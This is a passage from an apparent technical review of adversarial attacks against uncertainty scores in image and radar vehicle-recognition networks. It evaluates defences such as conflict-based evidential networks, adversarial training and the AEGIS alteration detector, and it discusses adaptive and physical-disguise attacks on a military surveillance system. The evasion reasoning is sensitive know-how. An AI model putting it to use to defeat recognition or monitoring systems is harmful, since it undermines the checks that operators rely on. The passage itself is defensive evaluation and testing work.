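An attack can also stop the recogniser from detecting the object. Ledda and colleagues tested a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Before the attack, its uncertainty was high where it had missed objects. An attack that pushed every pixel towards the "background" class lowered the uncertainty everywhere. In a surveillance system with separate detection and classification stages, such an object would never reach the classifier, so the classifier's uncertainty score could not flag it.

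### Evidential networks and the conflict defence

In 2021, Kopetzki and co-authors examined whether Dirichlet-based models, which include evidential and posterior networks, are reliable under attack. They also introduced a defence, Smoothed EDL, which makes predictions more stable under small changes to an image. Barker and colleagues compared Smoothed EDL with their own conflict-based method and found that it still left networks overconfident under attack.

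After running an evidential network on several altered copies of the image, this method averages their Dirichlet parameters to get ᾱₖ for each class, then calculates

α̃ₖ = ᾱₖ × exp(−δC)

C is a conflict score between 0 and 1, and δ here sets how strongly conflict reduces the parameters. C rises if the evidence for a class varies from copy to copy, or if one copy gives strong evidence for two classes. Suppose the average parameters for the three vehicles sum to 10, so the vacuity is 0.30. If δ is 1 and C is 0.7, the parameters shrink by half and the vacuity doubles to 0.60, but the reported name stays the same.

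The results below give the percentage of images each method accepted. The digit networks faced pictures of clothing, and the CIFAR-10 networks faced house numbers or CIFAR-100 images:

| Unfamiliar images | Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar, unaltered | Unfamiliar, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | EDL | 96.6 | 2.5 | 52.2 |
| | Smoothed EDL | 96.1 | 2.4 | 48.8 |
| | Conflict-based EDL | 94.2 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
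| House numbers | EDL | 67.3 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| | Smoothed EDL | 65.6 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| | Conflict-based EDL | 54.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | EDL | 63.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| | Smoothed EDL | 63.1 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| | Conflict-based EDL | 53.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 |

On clothing images, the attack raised ordinary EDL's acceptance rate from one in 40 to more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the robustness claimed in 2018. The acceptance rate of posterior networks rose from 3.6 to 61.1 percent, even though their density model limits the total evidence they can assign.

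The conflict-based method accepted far fewer attacked images, but on photographs it also rejected many more familiar ones. Barker and colleagues call the loss of familiar images marginal, which is fair for the digits but not for CIFAR-10. At the rates in the house-number test, the operator in the surveillance example would get about 444 false flags from the 980 known vehicles, compared with 320 from ordinary EDL. Most of the protection comes from averaging the altered copies, which cut the acceptance of attacked house numbers from 20.0 to 2.4 percent even without the conflict adjustment.

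The last two columns cast doubt on the strength of the attack. Against the conflict-based method, only 1.3 percent of attacked house numbers got through, compared with 4.7 percent of unaltered ones, so an enemy who understood the defence would not have altered them. On CIFAR-100, the attack was counterproductive even against ordinary EDL. The low figures therefore don't show how the method would fare against an adaptive attack, which would have to make the network confident about all the copies at once. Ledda and colleagues' attack on dropout did something similar across random passes, so there is no obvious reason an adaptive attack would be impossible here.

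### Adversarial training

Zeng and colleagues gave the attacker the final weights of their adversarially trained ensembles but tested only the weak, single-step version of the attack. It still cut the rejection rate of one of these ensembles from 93 to 42 percent.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) studied whether adversarial training improves the uncertainty score as well as accuracy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with six existing methods and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For each method, they measured the share of images that were accepted but misclassified, averaged over all thresholds.

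More accurate methods did not reliably have better uncertainty scores. A newer method averaged 69.9 percent accuracy over clean and attacked images, compared with 68.1 percent for basic adversarial training, but its share of accepted mistakes was slightly higher, at 8.00 percent against 7.85. The gap is small, but fewer mistakes should have reduced that share, so the score must have become worse at ranking them. With one training recipe, three of the stronger methods could accept only 18 to 26 percent of attacked images while keeping the error rate at 5 percent, and a person would have to check the rest.

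Sournac and colleagues combine adversarial training with an evidential network. During training, an attack changes each image to shift the network's Dirichlet parameters as far as possible, and the network learns to keep them steady. Average accuracy rose to 71.8 percent, from 70.3 percent for the best earlier method, and the share of accepted mistakes fell from 7.68 to 6.52 percent.

This training is meant to protect the evidence from attack. However, the reported tests used AutoAttack and similar methods, which use the network's weights but are designed to change its label. They don't show how well the network would resist an attacker who changed the label and then lowered the entropy for the mislabeled image. The tests also included no unfamiliar classes. Keeping the evidence steady helps when the network already labels a T-72 correctly, but if it confidently labels an unaltered image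 of an unfamiliar T-62 as a T-72, the same training preserves the mistake.

One of their experiments is weak evidence about ordinary EDL, so it doesn't settle the older claim that EDL is robust by itself. Without the step that keeps the parameters steady, average accuracy over clean and attacked images fell to 20.1 percent. A network that classified 90 percent of clean images correctly and no attacked ones would average 45 percent, so a lack of protection alone can't explain the result, and training probably failed in some broader way.

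### Detecting the alteration

Another approach is to look for signs that someone has altered the image. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) built a three-part detector. One network learns to recognise five types of attack. A second stage makes ten altered copies of the image and measures how much the predictions and internal features change. A small evidential network then uses those measurements to classify the image as clean or identify the attack that produced it.

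On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones ranged from 0.961 for single-step pixel changes to 0.883 for geometric distortions such as rotation. It was 0.865 for a combination of pixel changes and distortions that was absent from training. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean images would catch about 16 of 20 images attacked with single-step pixel changes and 9 of 20 attacked with the combination.

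Boughdiri and colleagues also tested attacks developed on other networks and obtained AUROC values between 0.882 and 0.912. These attacks rely on less knowledge of the system than white-box attacks do. The researchers report no attack designed to defeat all three parts together, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks remain a risk.

Some of the design is also hard to follow. According to the paper, the evidential network was trained only on clean images, yet it has to name five types of attack. The published algorithm doesn't pass the first network's result to the evidential network, although removing the first network reportedly lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.875. Other researchers would need to resolve these points before relying on the figures.

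Even a perfect version of this detector would identify only altered images, whereas an uncertainty score is supposed to flag unfamiliar vehicles. The detector should classify an ordinary photograph of a T-62 as clean because the image is unaltered. An army would need both this detector and a way of flagging unfamiliar vehicles.

### From image files to vehicles

These experiments changed digital images, mostly small pictures of objects or characters. None attacked a radar image or disguised a real vehicle. Boughdiri and colleagues included patches, which cover a small area and resemble something an enemy could print, but they list printed patches and real changes of viewpoint as untested. In radar, Inkawhich and colleagues trained a network on adversarially altered images, but editing a radar image is different from changing the vehicle in it.

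The digital results show that a small change to the input can make a network give an unfamiliar object a low uncertainty score. They don't show that an enemy could make that change in the field, and for radar they are weak evidence of it. An attacker who edits a file can set each pixel separately, but a physical change to a vehicle alters the echoes that form the image, which changes many pixels together. The effect also varies with the vehicle's heading, so a disguise that lowers the score from one direction may raise it from another. A system that views the target several times, or with both radar and infrared, might detect the inconsistency.

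The system is still vulnerable despite these difficulties. The enemy may need to fool it only once, from a predictable direction, and can make changes far larger than any in these tests. Some vehicles may need no disguise, because the recogniser already mistakes them for a listed type and gives them a low uncertainty score.

Testers could learn more about these attacks by using vehicle types left out of training and a threshold fixed beforehand. One group, with full knowledge of the defence, would try to lower the scores, first by altering recorded images and then by making physical changes on a controlled range. The testers would measure the share of unfamiliar vehicles accepted before and after the attack, and the share of known vehicles wrongly flagged.
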